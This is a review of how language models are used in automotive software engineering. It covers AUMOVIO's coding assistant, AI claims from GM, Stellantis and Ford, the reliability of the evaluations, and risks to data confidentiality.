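Participants agreed that people must review safety-critical code. They thought less review might be enough for low-risk work, such as documentation, tests and builds that never go into a product. Treating tests as low-risk is questionable, because a faulty test can miss a fault in the product.

Some developers at the electronics company hesitate to try AI tools because experimenting makes them look less productive in the company's metrics. Others worry about their jobs. At the machinery company, managers want to adopt AI, but one participant said the engineers had neither the mandate nor the support to carry it out.

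Sun and Staron recruited people who were already working on AI projects, so their study gives little indication of how widespread these practices are. The evidence for some of the practices is also thin. For example, they report that two companies standardised their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other software, but the person quoted from the second company asks for a mandate from management and doesn't mention the protocol. Nobody measured whether any of the practices saved time or prevented faults.

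### The generate, edit and verify tools at AUMOVIO

In October 2026, Zinovyeva and colleagues described an assistant that developers at the supplier AUMOVIO had tried on production code. It connects to the code editor through MCP and has three tools. "Generate" writes the body of a function from its name, inputs and documentation. "Edit" changes existing code, and "verify" checks code against a set of rules.

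Most coding agents decide when to check their own work. AUMOVIO's agent can also call "verify" itself, but developers can run "verify" whenever they like, on any code, including code written by a person. The researchers give developers this option because they consider a model poorly suited to judge whether its own code needs a closer look.

The researchers built a dataset from several AUMOVIO projects to adapt the assistant to vehicle software. Their software split the source files into functions and looked up the full text of the requirements cited in each function's comment. It then added any design diagram the comment referred to and descriptions of the other functions the code could call. The researchers kept only functions whose documentation described the intended behaviour fully enough, which probably made the task easier than everyday work, where requirements often have gaps. Of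 the more than 6,000 functions, they held back 822 for testing, 574 in C and 248 in C++.

They compared two ways of adapting a model, prompting and fine-tuning. With prompting, the model stays unchanged and receives the requirements, the diagram and the complete rules with each request. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the engineers' own code. They fine-tuned one version on all the training functions and a "curated" version on a set without near-duplicates. Both versions received the same detailed prompts in the test, so the comparison shows only what fine-tuning adds to such a prompt.

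The researchers scored the code with simple programs that search its text for patterns. The coding rules include checking a pointer before using it, and the architecture rules include keeping software layers separate. MISRA and AUTOSAR inspired both sets, but the checkers leave out every rule that requires following data through the program. The table shows the average number of violations per function and how long users waited for a result.

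| Author of the code | C, coding | C, architecture | C++, coding | C++, architecture | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompting | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 | 110 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 | 94 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned (curated) | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompting | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 | 29 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, prompting | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 | 15 |
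| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 | – |

### Why generated C scored better than shipped code

In C, every model's code had fewer violations than the engineers' code, which was already in production vehicles. The best model had 1.22 coding violations per function, about half the engineers' 2.45. After examining the code, Zinovyeva and colleagues concluded that the models had written the kind of C that the checkers score well, rather than better C.

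Suppose a function checks that a pointer is valid and then passes it to three helper functions. An engineer may leave the check out of the helpers because they never receive an invalid pointer. The checker analyzes each function separately, so it reports three violations. If a model writes the same code but repeats the check in every helper, the checker reports none, although the program behaves the same.

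The extra checks would help if other code later called a helper with an invalid pointer. But they take up memory, which is scarce in an ECU, and each adds another path through the code. That makes it harder to work out the longest the function can take, which engineers need to know when a brake or engine has to respond within milliseconds.

The models also had an advantage over the engineers because their prompts contained the rules that the researchers later used for scoring, while the engineers had written their code before the assistant existed.

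In C++, the engineers had the fewest coding violations, 0.84 per function compared to 1.25 for the best model. The C++ rules depend more on AUMOVIO's own conventions for interfaces and software layers, which the engineers follow routinely, so adding checks everywhere does less to reduce violations.

Fine-tuning on the curated data brought the model's coding scores closer to the engineers' in both languages, which meant more violations in C and fewer in C++. Zinovyeva and colleagues suggest that company conventions are hard to explain in a prompt but easy to learn from repeated examples. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to write like the engineers, including habits that count as violations in C. This explanation fits the version trained on all the data less well, because its C++ coding score got slightly worse. The researchers ran no significance tests and don't call either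 method better.

The violation count does not measure whether the code works. Zinovyeva and colleagues did not compile the generated functions, run unit tests on them or check them against their requirements, so a function that checked its inputs and then did nothing could get a perfect score. They recommend their checkers only as a quick filter before code goes to established checking tools.

### Nine developers for two weeks

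In the pilot, nine volunteer developers at AUMOVIO used the assistant on their own production tasks for two weeks, then filled in a survey. The researchers did not record how often anyone used the tools, whether the generated code ended up in a product, or how much editing it needed first.

The developers were moderately positive about the assistant. On average, they rated the experience 3.89 out of 5 and their willingness to recommend it 4 out of 5. Their average productivity rating was 4.67 on a seven-point scale, which is a small improvement if the midpoint means no change. Four developers used the assistant daily and four rarely, so the averages cover very different levels of use.

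One developer said the output "always" conformed to the rules, five said "most of the time", two said "sometimes" and one said "never". These answers are hard to reconcile with the finding that the output had fewer violations than production code in C. The developers may have noticed problems that the pattern checkers miss, or may have been harder to satisfy.

Six of the eight developers who stated a preference chose prompting over fine-tuning, possibly because it was faster. In the pilot, the prompted models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Pro, which answered in 15 to 29 seconds, while the fine-tuned models took 85 to 94 seconds. The two groups ran on different computing services, so fine-tuning may not have caused the delay.

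Zinovyeva and colleagues present "verify" as the most-used tool in the pilot and conclude that developers treat checking as a separate step. The survey hardly supports this ranking, because "verify" received four mentions and the other two tools received three each. With only nine respondents, the researchers themselves consider only large differences informative. Developers also used "verify" on human-written code, which is better evidence for the design because they could not have done this with an assistant that checked only its own output.

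The pilot shows that developers can fit such an assistant into production work and that some will use it every day. It doesn't show that they finished more work or that the work had fewer faults.

### Faster coding and slower review

Data from other software companies suggest that faster coding may not speed up delivery by as much. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million records of coding, task tracking and meetings from 718 firms. The firms adopted AI assistants and agents at different times, so the study could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not.

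Coding assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but the firms' software output rose by less. With agents, code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

This is stronger evidence than a survey because it comes from records of work instead of people's impressions. The firms are not specifically carmakers, but the problem could be worse in vehicle software, where developers must review every change and trace it to a requirement. A tool like "verify" might save reviewers some work by catching routine violations before they see the code. Zinovyeva and colleagues did not measure review time, so their pilot can't show whether it does.

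### GM and the 90% figure

On the 28 April earnings call for GM's first-quarter results (GM, 2026), chief executive Mary Barra told investors that AI generates nearly 90% of the autonomy team's code, according to Jalopnik's *Almost 90% Of GM's Next-Gen Super Cruise Code Is AI-Generated* (2026). The team is working on a driving system, due in the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028, that will let drivers take their eyes off the road.

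Barra's reported remarks don't name a model, but an AI tool that writes code in 2026 is almost certainly a language model. The coverage doesn't define the figure, so it could include code that engineers then rewrote, or code for simulators and data processing that will never run in a car. It also covers only one team at GM. South (2026), in *GM’s CEO*, reported the figure under a headline announcing that humans no longer code self-driving cars. That goes further than Barra did, since engineers may still decide what the code should do and whether to accept it.

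GM says that it simulates about 100 years of human driving every day, and it has begun road tests in California and Michigan. Heavy testing is a sensible response to a large volume of generated code, but the number of simulated years doesn't show whether the simulations include the situations in which the code would fail. Jalopnik's writer hoped that qualified people were reviewing all of the code. The share of code that is generated doesn't show whether they are, and a team could generate 90% of its code without delivering any sooner if reviewers can't keep up.

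Barra's other examples, in Fortune's *GM CEO Mary Barra wants you to buy self-driving cars* (2026), are further from software development. She describes a tool that predicts a car's aerodynamics from a designer's sketch, and a factory worker who used AI to start up new equipment faster. The aerodynamics tool lets designers try more shapes, but it's probably a model trained on airflow instead of text. GM still tests the final prototype in a wind tunnel.

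*GM Is Building New V8s, EVs, and Self-Driving Cars at Once* (Feder, 2026) reports that GM senior vice president Jaclyn McQuaid said in October that AI could halve development time. Her estimate is a forecast rather than a result from a finished car.

Chemello (2026), in *GM Fully Believes AI Will Help Make Its Cars Better And Faster*, is more sceptical, noting that GM has laid off thousands of workers while hiring people with AI skills, and asking what problems the savings might cause later. Layoffs would lower GM's costs even if AI didn't make the remaining engineers more productive, so lower costs alone would be poor evidence that the tools work.

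### Six weeks at Stellantis

Joydip Saha, who manages the hands-free driving project at Stellantis, the owner of Chrysler and Jeep, told Fortune that his team had built the system for the Cherokee in six weeks with the help of AI tools. He said that a similar project used to take 12 to 18 months. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The best thing that you can do for your career*, reports the claim after two days of interviews at the company's technology centre in Michigan.

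Taken literally, Saha's figures make the new project about 9 to 13 times as fast. But he was comparing two different projects from memory, and the article doesn't say where either one started or ended. The newer team may have reused earlier software. Saha had already worked on the cars the company supplied for Waymo's first robotaxis, and on automated driving with other partners. The vehicle he demonstrated was still a prototype with a safety cut-off switch. It handled traffic on suburban roads smoothly but headed for the wrong exit in the company's car park, and Saha had to put his hands on the wheel. Building a working prototype in six weeks is impressive, but a carmaker still has to test it and collect safety evidence before selling the system.

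Saha doesn't let his engineers use AI to design the architecture, because he thinks they would forget how to debug the software. He believes engineers working on a safety-critical system have to be able to answer every question about it.

Other Stellantis engineers told Lichtenberg that AI had reduced yearlong projects to weeks and overnight simulations to minutes. Nearly all the engineers who described such savings also described checking the AI's work, but none of the reported savings are net of the time spent checking. The article mostly refers to "AI" without naming the tools. Language models may well have helped with code, but the faster simulations probably come from models trained on the results of earlier simulations.

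A Stellantis official in India said that experts using AI could deliver "2x, 5x or even 10x" improvements, according to Autocar Pro's *How Stellantis Is Using AI to Build Cars Faster and Smarter*. The range is so wide that the claim is a slogan rather than a measurement. More usefully, the official said that the gains depend on people who already understand engines, materials or software. Stellantis is still hiring engineers, which suggests that it believes this.

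Stellantis also wants to cut the time it takes to develop a whole vehicle from four years to 24 months, starting with two models in 2027. Meeting that target would be better evidence than any individual engineer's estimate, but the company is changing more than its AI tools, so it would be hard to isolate the tools' effect.

### Ford's experienced engineers

In June 2026, Ford announced that it had brought in 350 experienced engineers over three years to improve quality, partly because its automated systems had fallen short of its expectations. Ford's executives gave a less dramatic account than many news reports, which presented this as a company rehiring people to repair damage done by AI.

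In TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra said that Ford had relied more and more on "automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly expected AI to produce a high-quality product from its existing design requirements. The experienced engineers now run mandatory quality meetings, train younger colleagues and reprogram the AI tools. Only some are former Ford employees. Others came from suppliers, and Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars, Then Rehired Humans* adds that the total includes promotions.

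Nothing in these reports shows that a language model was involved. The clearest hint is that in TTNews's version, Poon talks about "ingesting" the design requirements, which could mean that Ford fed the documents to a language model. But Carscoops has "adjusting" instead, which doesn't suggest this. A language model is also less likely, at least at first, because the hiring began around mid-2023, when carmakers had barely started trying them. At least some of the disappointing systems were probably older.

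The only system Ford describes in detail is for factories. It uses smartphone cameras to check hoses and electrical connections on the assembly line, and alerts a worker when it finds a problem. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that Ford has more than 1,000 of these cameras in 33 plants. Ford presents the system as a success.

The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the case in its database of harm linked to AI as *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026). It classes the case as an incident, meaning that AI contributed to actual harm, here defective vehicles. The classification relies on a news article, and the executives' remarks support it less strongly. According to Carscoops, Poon also said that many experienced people had left before anyone could pass their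 knowledge on to the AI systems. Their departure could have lowered quality with or without AI.

Ford has since risen from tenth to first among mainstream brands in the J.D. Power survey of new-car quality, which covers the first three months of ownership. Chief executive Jim Farley says the company is already saving hundreds of millions of dollars on warranties and recalls. Ford still recalls more vehicles than any other carmaker in America, but many of the recalls concern older designs, and Galhotra expects the number to fall as newer vehicles replace them.

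Ford kept its AI tools and got better results after experienced engineers corrected them. It introduced weekly design reviews at the same time, so the survey can't show whether the engineers would have achieved the same with the reviews and no AI. Farley mostly credits the hard work of Ford's employees.

Ford's software testing is closer to the work of AUMOVIO's developers. Carscoops reports that Ford uses more than 100,000 AI-powered tests to look for unusual conditions in which its software fails. Poon says that because the tests are highly automated, the company can repeat the whole validation after a late change. That is useful even if AI only wrote the tests, because teams are most tempted to skip tests after a late change. Ford has also set up a 40-person software quality team. It hasn't said what kind of AI the tests use, how many faults they have found or how many they have missed.

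## What the evaluations measured and how far they can be trusted

Research papers usually give more figures than company announcements, but a 90% score may mean that the code compiled, that it passed its tests or that an expert approved of it. The table compares six of the main studies.

| Study | Task | Data | Sample | Compared with | Measure | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Risk rating | Industrial hazard workshops | 1,000 test cases | Simple rule-based program | Macro-F1, accuracy, LLM judge | Nine models of 2026 |
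| Petrovic and colleagues | Changes to a car's architecture | Small examples | 10 runs per task | None | Share of correct answers | GPT-4o |
| Patil and colleagues | C code from specifications | Scania's production code | 42 programs for 3 modules | Scania's own code | Compilation, formal proof | GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo |
| Wang and colleagues | Tests for truck software | Volvo's truck APIs | Sets of 41, 109 and 193 APIs | Two engineers, on 12 APIs | Pass rate, coverage, faults found | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and 3.1 70B, GPT-4o |
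| Zinovyeva and colleagues | C and C++ functions | AUMOVIO's production code | 822 functions, 9 developers | Engineers' code | Rule violations, user survey | Qwen3-32B, Claude Sonnet 4, Nova Pro |
| Abboush and colleagues | Fault diagnosis | Simulated petrol engine | 38 recordings | None | Accuracy, macro-F1 | Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B |

None of the six compares a language model with both engineers and a simpler program on the same task.

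### Similarity, compilation and rule counts

Similarity scores such as BLEU can be high for a text with a serious error, such as the wrong requirement number. They can also be low for a good test, because the same test can be worded in many ways. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (Folorunsho and Reza, 2026) reviews 26 studies, most of them from outside the car industry. In one, Arora and colleagues generated test scenarios for Austrian Post that scored only 0.092 out of 1 on BLEU, yet four experts found them relevant and practical to run. Zinovyeva and colleagues decided against using similarity as a main measure because it is a poor indicator of whether code follows the required standards.

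A program that compiles is valid C and doesn't use names that don't exist. Of Patil and colleagues' 42 programs, 35 compiled, all without warnings. The researchers also checked these programs against all but one of the rules in "the power of 10", a short list for safety-critical code, and all 35 passed. Only 12 had a complete proof. Some of the other 23 may be correct, but neither the compiler nor the rules could distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. The rules were easy to satisfy because they mostly restrict things these small modules hardly need, such as loops and dynamic memory.

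Redundant code can also score well on rule counts. AUMOVIO's checkers gave generated C better scores than the engineers' code largely because it repeated checks already made elsewhere in the program.

### Tests and proofs

Passing tests is better evidence if the tests would fail on faulty code. Suppose a truck's brake lights should come on only if the truck is in its normal state and the supply voltage is not low. One test uses the normal state and good voltage, and checks that the lights are on. Another uses a different state and low voltage, and checks that they are off. Together they cover both outcomes and both values of each condition, but a program that never checked the voltage would pass both tests. A stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

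Generated tests often fall short of MC/DC. In another study in Folorunsho and Reza's review, Korraprolu and colleagues had six general-purpose models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 3, write tests for 25 requirements. On average, 97% of the tests ran, but MC/DC was only 43.9%.

Planting faults in the code measures more directly whether tests can find them. When Alagarsamy and colleagues did this with tests from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, the tests ran 61.7% of the code but caught only 18.9% of the planted faults. For the same reason, the 22 real faults that Wang and colleagues' tool found in Volvo's new APIs are better evidence than its 98% pass rate on APIs that already worked.

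A formal proof is the strongest of these measures because it covers every input that the specification allows. But it doesn't cover requirements that the specification leaves out, such as how long the function may take. Sevenhuijsen and colleagues write that a program verified against their sample specification is "guaranteed to implement the intended behavior correctly", which is true only if the specification captures all of the intended behavior.

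### Expert ratings, LLM judges and surveys

Experts can judge whether a hazard is realistic or a test is worth running, which a compiler cannot do. But they mostly judge the output they are given, and a missing hazard is harder to notice than a wrong one, so a high rating is weak evidence that an analysis is complete.

An LLM judge can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it may miss the same errors as the model it grades. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that a generator and a checker from the same model family can both miss the same defect. Checking the judge against experts, as Wu and colleagues did, reduces this risk, at least for the kinds of answer in the sample.

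User surveys measure whether people like a tool, not whether it improves their work. At AUMOVIO, eight of the nine developers found the assistant easy to integrate. Five rated its reasoning as accurate and the other four were neutral. Most of the nine people who answered the questionnaire in Petrovic and colleagues' 2025 survey said generative AI made them more efficient, but nobody measured whether it did.

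*Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025), which includes an experiment on AUTOSAR component models, reports response times but not the person-hours spent preparing the system, building the checkers or reviewing the output. The paper acknowledges that its figures therefore don't establish any saving in human effort.

### What ten trials can show

In Petrovic and colleagues' study of changes to a car's architecture, GPT-4o made the right decision about a camera in all ten runs. Its true success rate could still be well below 100%. If that rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of ten successes is *p*¹⁰. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the rate at which ten successes would have only a 2.5% chance of happening:

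p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69

The interval runs from about 69% to 100%, so a model that fails 30% of the time could, with some luck, get a perfect score.

GPT-4o produced the right installation commands in nine of the ten runs. The lower end of that interval is the rate at which nine or more successes would have a 2.5% chance:

10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.55

The upper end is the rate at which nine or fewer successes would have a 2.5% chance:

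1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.997

The interval is about 55% to 99.7%. It overlaps so much with the first that the results give no reason to think one task is easier than the other. By the same method, showing a success rate of at least 99% would take 368 successes without a failure.

These intervals also reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same task. Ten more runs of the camera example would narrow the interval but would not show how GPT-4o handles a different car.

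Small samples can still reveal large differences. Shakthi and colleagues, whose study is also in the review of 26 studies, had four models write test cases from ten satellite requirements documents. GPT-4 got nine right and Mistral-7B got two, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini-Pro got six, and the gap between it and GPT-4 could easily be due to chance.

Some rankings remain uncertain even with large samples. With 1,000 cases, the margin of error on GPT-5.5's 41.5% accuracy in rating hazards is about three percentage points. But the three best macro-F1 scores for the safety level were 0.261, 0.260 and 0.259, and Wu and colleagues report no confidence intervals for them, so GPT-5.5's first place is weak evidence that it is better at this task.

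Many studies, including the one by Patil and colleagues, also ran each set-up only once, although the same prompt can produce different answers. *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* used three repetitions, but ran its second model with only one random seed. According to *CASP* (2025), which presents a larger dataset for verifying C code, the studies by Patil and colleagues and by Sevenhuijsen and colleagues used too few code samples to support strong conclusions.

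### Reference answers and missing comparisons

Researchers often write the reference answers themselves, so a misunderstanding can affect both the system and its test. *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* used some specifications both to guide generation and to decide whether to accept the result. In one of its three experiments, the researchers tested the search component on the same cases they had used to develop it. Wang and colleagues reduced the risk of shared mistakes by having vehicle experts write the reference tests and asking the API developers to confirm the faults.

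Few evaluations compare a tool with people, and those that do need to test both on the same cases. Wang and colleagues had two engineers test ten APIs, five of them faulty. The engineers found every faulty API with a precision of 91%, and the researchers report 90% for the tool. But the tool's figure matches its result on the full set of 109 APIs, where 38 of its 42 alarms were correct. If the 90% comes from that set, the engineers and the tool were not tested on the same set of APIs.

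Comparisons with simpler software are just as useful. Wang and colleagues mention fuzzy matching, which pairs names with similar spellings, as an alternative to a language model for linking attributes, but they didn't test it.

Every study of a language model should compare it with a simple rule-based program, because such programs can be hard to beat. Wu and colleagues' rule-based program beat most of the 18 language-model set-ups on controllability. In work with Scania that Folorunsho and Reza review, Medeshetty and colleagues used hand-written rules to turn requirements for electronic control units into test specifications, which cut the time per test case from about 24 hours to five minutes. The rules were 95% accurate for requirements with one signal, 75% for those with up to four and 60% for those with more. A language model would be most useful on the complicated requirements, but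 a study that reports only one average can't show whether it helps there.

### Private data and public code

AUMOVIO's code, rules and checkers are private, so outsiders cannot repeat Zinovyeva and colleagues' comparison. Folorunsho and Reza describe the same problem in test generation. The studies with the most thorough industrial evaluations used data that the companies couldn't release, while those with public benchmarks evaluated industrial use less thoroughly. The field has no common set of requirements with reference tests, so nobody can tell whether 90% coverage in one study is better than 80% in another. Folorunsho and Reza propose a shared benchmark that covers several industries and sorts requirements by complexity. Their detailed comparison rests on their own ratings of eight selected studies, but the lack of a common benchmark is clear from all 26 studies.

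Inconsistencies in Abboush and colleagues' paper also make the study harder to reproduce. One passage gives a window length of 20 time steps and a step of three, while another gives a length of 100 and a step of 10. In one passage the prompt includes an identifier for the source file, but in another the training prompts exclude the file's name. The second discrepancy matters because a file name that described the injected fault would give away the answer.

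A model may have seen public test data, including the answers, during training. This problem, known as contamination, can affect both programming-contest problems and published safety analyses. A high score may then reflect memorized answers, and the model may do worse on a new function.

Private industrial code largely avoids the risk that a model saw the test code during training. Patil and colleagues argue that using Scania's unpublished modules removes this risk completely. The 193 APIs that Wang and colleagues tested were newly developed, so the models could not have seen them either. This is an advantage over most public benchmarks, and it partly makes up for the fact that nobody else can check the results. Not every private test is representative, though. A model has probably seen plenty of other brake-light code, so it may do better on a brake-light function than on an unusual one.

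Publishing the data lets others check the results, but later models may then be trained on it. A carmaker could instead publish sample cases and run other researchers' systems on test cases it keeps secret. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's reference answers.

### Old failures and new models

Much of the evidence concerns models that a company would no longer choose. In Petrovic and colleagues' 2025 survey, all six entries in the code-generation table involve GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, some alongside smaller open models. The survey team used Google's NotebookLM, which is based on a language model, to help extract such summaries. The survey needs checking against the original studies, because the team correctly listed Patil and colleagues' three truck modules in one table but elsewhere wrongly credited Patil's group with cruise-control code.

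Several well-known failures come from models from 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT's mistakes about water heaters date from 2023. GPT-4o never got the simulated pedestrian tests fully correct, and it was among the models that invented wiper signals. These failures show what to test in a newer model, but not how often it will fail.

Other weaknesses have shrunk. In 2024, about a quarter of GPT-4 Turbo's formal rules for checking vehicle designs did not load. In a 2026 study with different requirements, GPT-5 wrote 91 of 115 rules with the right meaning. None of the five chatbots that Umer tested in 2025 wrote code that complied with MISRA C++. In 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed a MISRA C check on one of two Scania modules. The tests differ, so they can't show exactly how much the models improved.

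Some problems have appeared again with models from 2026. The newer models that Wu and colleagues tested were still weak at judging controllability, an ability already in doubt in 2025. GPT-5.5 found only 30% of the problems that evaluators had identified in a set of space-station requirements. In tests that included Gemini 3.1 Pro, models were still clearly worse at turning state diagrams into code than at drawing the diagrams. These results deserve more weight than the older failures, although later models may do better.

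A failure can also come from the set-up rather than the model. After fine-tuning, Mistral 7B correctly diagnosed only 4 of Abboush and colleagues' 38 recordings. The larger Mistral Small 24B, given solved examples in its prompt, was the best single model at a similar task in *LLM Ensemble Fault Classification for Automotive HiL Validation* (2026). Model size may explain some of the difference, but the first result is poor evidence against Mistral's models in general.

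Repeating the same test on each new model would distinguish progress in the models from differences between tests. Wang and colleagues did this on a small scale, with 12 APIs, and found that coverage of the expert tests rose from 73% with GPT-3.5 to 85% with GPT-4o. They also recorded the exact version of each model, so others can repeat the work while those versions remain available. Researchers can keep their own copies of open models such as Llama 3.1, but they depend on OpenAI for access to GPT-4o.

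## Keeping engineering data confidential

The companies behind these studies keep their data private for reasons that also limit which language models their engineers may use. Requirements often belong to someone else. For example, a carmaker may give a supplier the specification of a future brake system under a non-disclosure agreement while the supplier also works for the carmaker's competitors. Source code contains years of a company's own engineering work. Vehicle records can compromise privacy, since a fault recording with a vehicle identification number, a date and a location can show where a particular driver was.

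### How data gets out

An engineer who pastes a requirement into a hosted assistant sends it to the assistant's provider. This may breach a strict non-disclosure agreement even if nobody at the provider reads the text. Some forms of encryption let a provider process text without seeing it, but *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) notes that the amount of computation they need limits their use with language models.

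The provider may also keep the text that engineers send. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) assumes a curious but not malicious provider that logs requests, may retain them for debugging or training, and may have to hand them over under a subpoena. The paper lists project codenames, customer names and the subject of the question among the things that need protecting. For example, an engineer who asks why a battery housing cracks reveals that some project has cracked housings.

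Fine-tuning adds another risk, because a model can memorise its training examples. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, fine-tuned three sizes of an open code model, StarCoder2, on 20,000 public Java files. They gave each model 100-token excerpts from these files and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, did so for 63.1% of passages that appeared more than three times in the training files, up from 26.3% before fine-tuning. For passages that appeared only once, the rate rose from 2.4% to 4.9%.

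In Salerno and colleagues' results, smaller models were more prone to this kind of leak only for the most repeated passages, although the paper concludes that they are more prone in general. For passages that appeared one, two or three times, the largest model, with 15 billion parameters, reproduced more than the smallest. Much of the recovered text was boilerplate. Among passages that appeared three times, the smallest model reproduced 65% of the licence notices but 25% of the program logic.

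Removing duplicates before training therefore seems worthwhile. Zinovyeva and colleagues did this for one of their two fine-tuned models at AUMOVIO, and that model should be less likely to reproduce the company's code than the one trained on all the data.

Data can also cross project boundaries inside a company. A search index ranks passages by how well they match the question, regardless of who may read them. If a supplier keeps two carmakers' brake specifications in one index, an engineer on one carmaker's project who asks about pedal travel may get text from the other carmaker's document. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, tested this with synthetic documents. Without access checks, 98% to 100% of their test questions returned another organisation's text. They designed the questions to probe for this weakness, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

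The index is also a second copy of the documents. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval systems, warns that weak permissions on the database can expose the stored passages directly.

### What nine answers can show

In a July 2025 survey of about 60 publications, Petrovic and colleagues found that OpenAI's hosted models dominated code generation, while researchers working directly with requirements tended to use smaller models that can run locally. Nine partners in the team's own research project on central car computers also answered a questionnaire. Most used generative AI for code, but only one used it for requirements, a gap the team attributes to confidentiality.

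This is plausible, but none of the six questions asked for a reason. Code is confidential too, yet most respondents used AI for it. Requirements may be more sensitive because they often belong to a customer. But respondents may have found the tools less useful for requirements, or their organisations may have had no suitable tool.

Nine answers are also weak evidence about the industry. Even if the nine respondents had been chosen at random, a result of one in nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.3% to 48%. They were not chosen at random, and some may work for the same company.

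A larger study suggests that confidentiality is a common concern but not the only one. For *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry*, Felder, Eisenreich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 109, without restricting the study to carmakers. Interviewees from large companies described policies that forbid public models. Those from smaller companies feared losing intellectual property but lacked the infrastructure to host a model themselves. In the survey, 47% rated privacy and security a severe challenge, and 51% rated hallucinations a severe challenge. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and LinkedIn, so these percentages are rough too.

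### What a local model costs in quality

Uygun and Momodu (2024) were early to try local models on this problem. According to a survey by Petrovic and colleagues, the pair used five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, all compressed to need less memory, to answer questions about requirements and regulations. The survey gives no results for these models, and much better ones of that size now exist.

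The table compares hosted models with models that a company could run itself, using results from 2025 and 2026.

| Study | Task and measure | Hosted | Can run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Turning descriptions into design models, precision | GPT-4o: 95% | Llama 3.1 70B: 84%, Llama 3.1 8B: 74% |
| Pavel and colleagues, 2025 | Wiper program from a template | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: worked after repair | Seven small models: no sensible code |
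| Petrovic, 2026 | Checking and correcting the order of events | GPT-5: up to 100% | Qwen3.5-122B and Gemma 4 31B: 80% to 90% |
| Zinovyeva and colleagues, 2026 | Coding-rule violations per C function | Claude Sonnet 4: 1.80 | Qwen3-32B: 1.22 |

The loss is large for the smallest models and modest for the larger ones. Qwen3-32B's lead in the last row is weak evidence of better code, because those checkers give higher scores for redundant checks. Retrieval can close the gap on some tasks. At BMW, it enabled open Llama models to match GPT-4o on questions about manuals and quality tickets. Open and commercial models also did similarly well at writing Volvo's truck tests, and small models were useful for sorting faults on a test rig.

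The better local models need hardware with a lot of memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes, one with 32 billion about 64, and one with 122 billion about 244. Compression reduces this but usually lowers quality somewhat. So the companies that can host the best open models are mostly those that can also afford a private contract with a cloud provider.

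### What each protection leaves open

Running a model locally keeps prompts away from an outside provider, but it does not protect them from other people and programs inside the company. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, examined popular programs for running open models on a personal computer. They recovered prompts from memory after the model had answered, and found that some programs also stored prompts unencrypted. A flaw in one program, llama.cpp, let a logged-in user restore another user's saved conversation in all 200 trials. On 4 July 2026, they also counted 32,723 publicly reachable internet servers running another program, Ollama.

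These are consumer programs, and a carmaker's IT department may run something more secure. But a fifth of the people Felder and colleagues surveyed used Ollama, so hobbyists are not the only people who use such programs.

Running the language model locally keeps data confidential only if every other part of the system is local too. Pan and colleagues used a small Llama model for their task but an OpenAI model for the search step, which would have sent parts of a real specification outside the company.

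A private cloud contract is a compromise in which the company rents computing from a cloud provider, which runs the model under agreed terms on storage and training. Zinovyeva and colleagues used this approach for AUMOVIO's assistant, which ran in Amazon's cloud even when the model was the open Qwen3-32B. Such a contract can keep prompts from the company that developed the model, but the cloud provider still processes them. *LLM-Redactor* treats the cloud provider as untrusted as well. A provider that promises not to train on the data may still keep it.

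De-identification removes names, numbers and other identifying details before the text leaves the company or, as with SAFARI's hazard cases, before researchers publish it. In *Ask Without Telling* (2026), removing sensitive values barely hid the purpose of a task from a cloud model that tried to guess it from the questions it received. The model's first guess was right 94% to 99% of the time with the original text and 93% to 99% with the values removed. The paper proposes having a small local model rewrite the question in different terms, and every subtask in its benchmark still succeeded with this method. Engineering questions may be harder to disguise, because the answer can depend on the detail that needs hiding.

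In GateLens, Volvo's assistant for release decisions, Khoee and colleagues give the language model a description of the tables but not the test results in them. The model writes code that runs on the results inside the company. The user's question and the column names still reach the model, and these could include the name of an unreleased function.

Access control limits which documents the search can return to each user. In Arceo and Narsing's test, it eliminated leaks between organisations and added almost no delay. They recommend applying the filter during the search, because filtering afterwards can leave too few relevant passages. They also warn that agents often use tools with their own permissions instead of the user's, which can bypass the filter.

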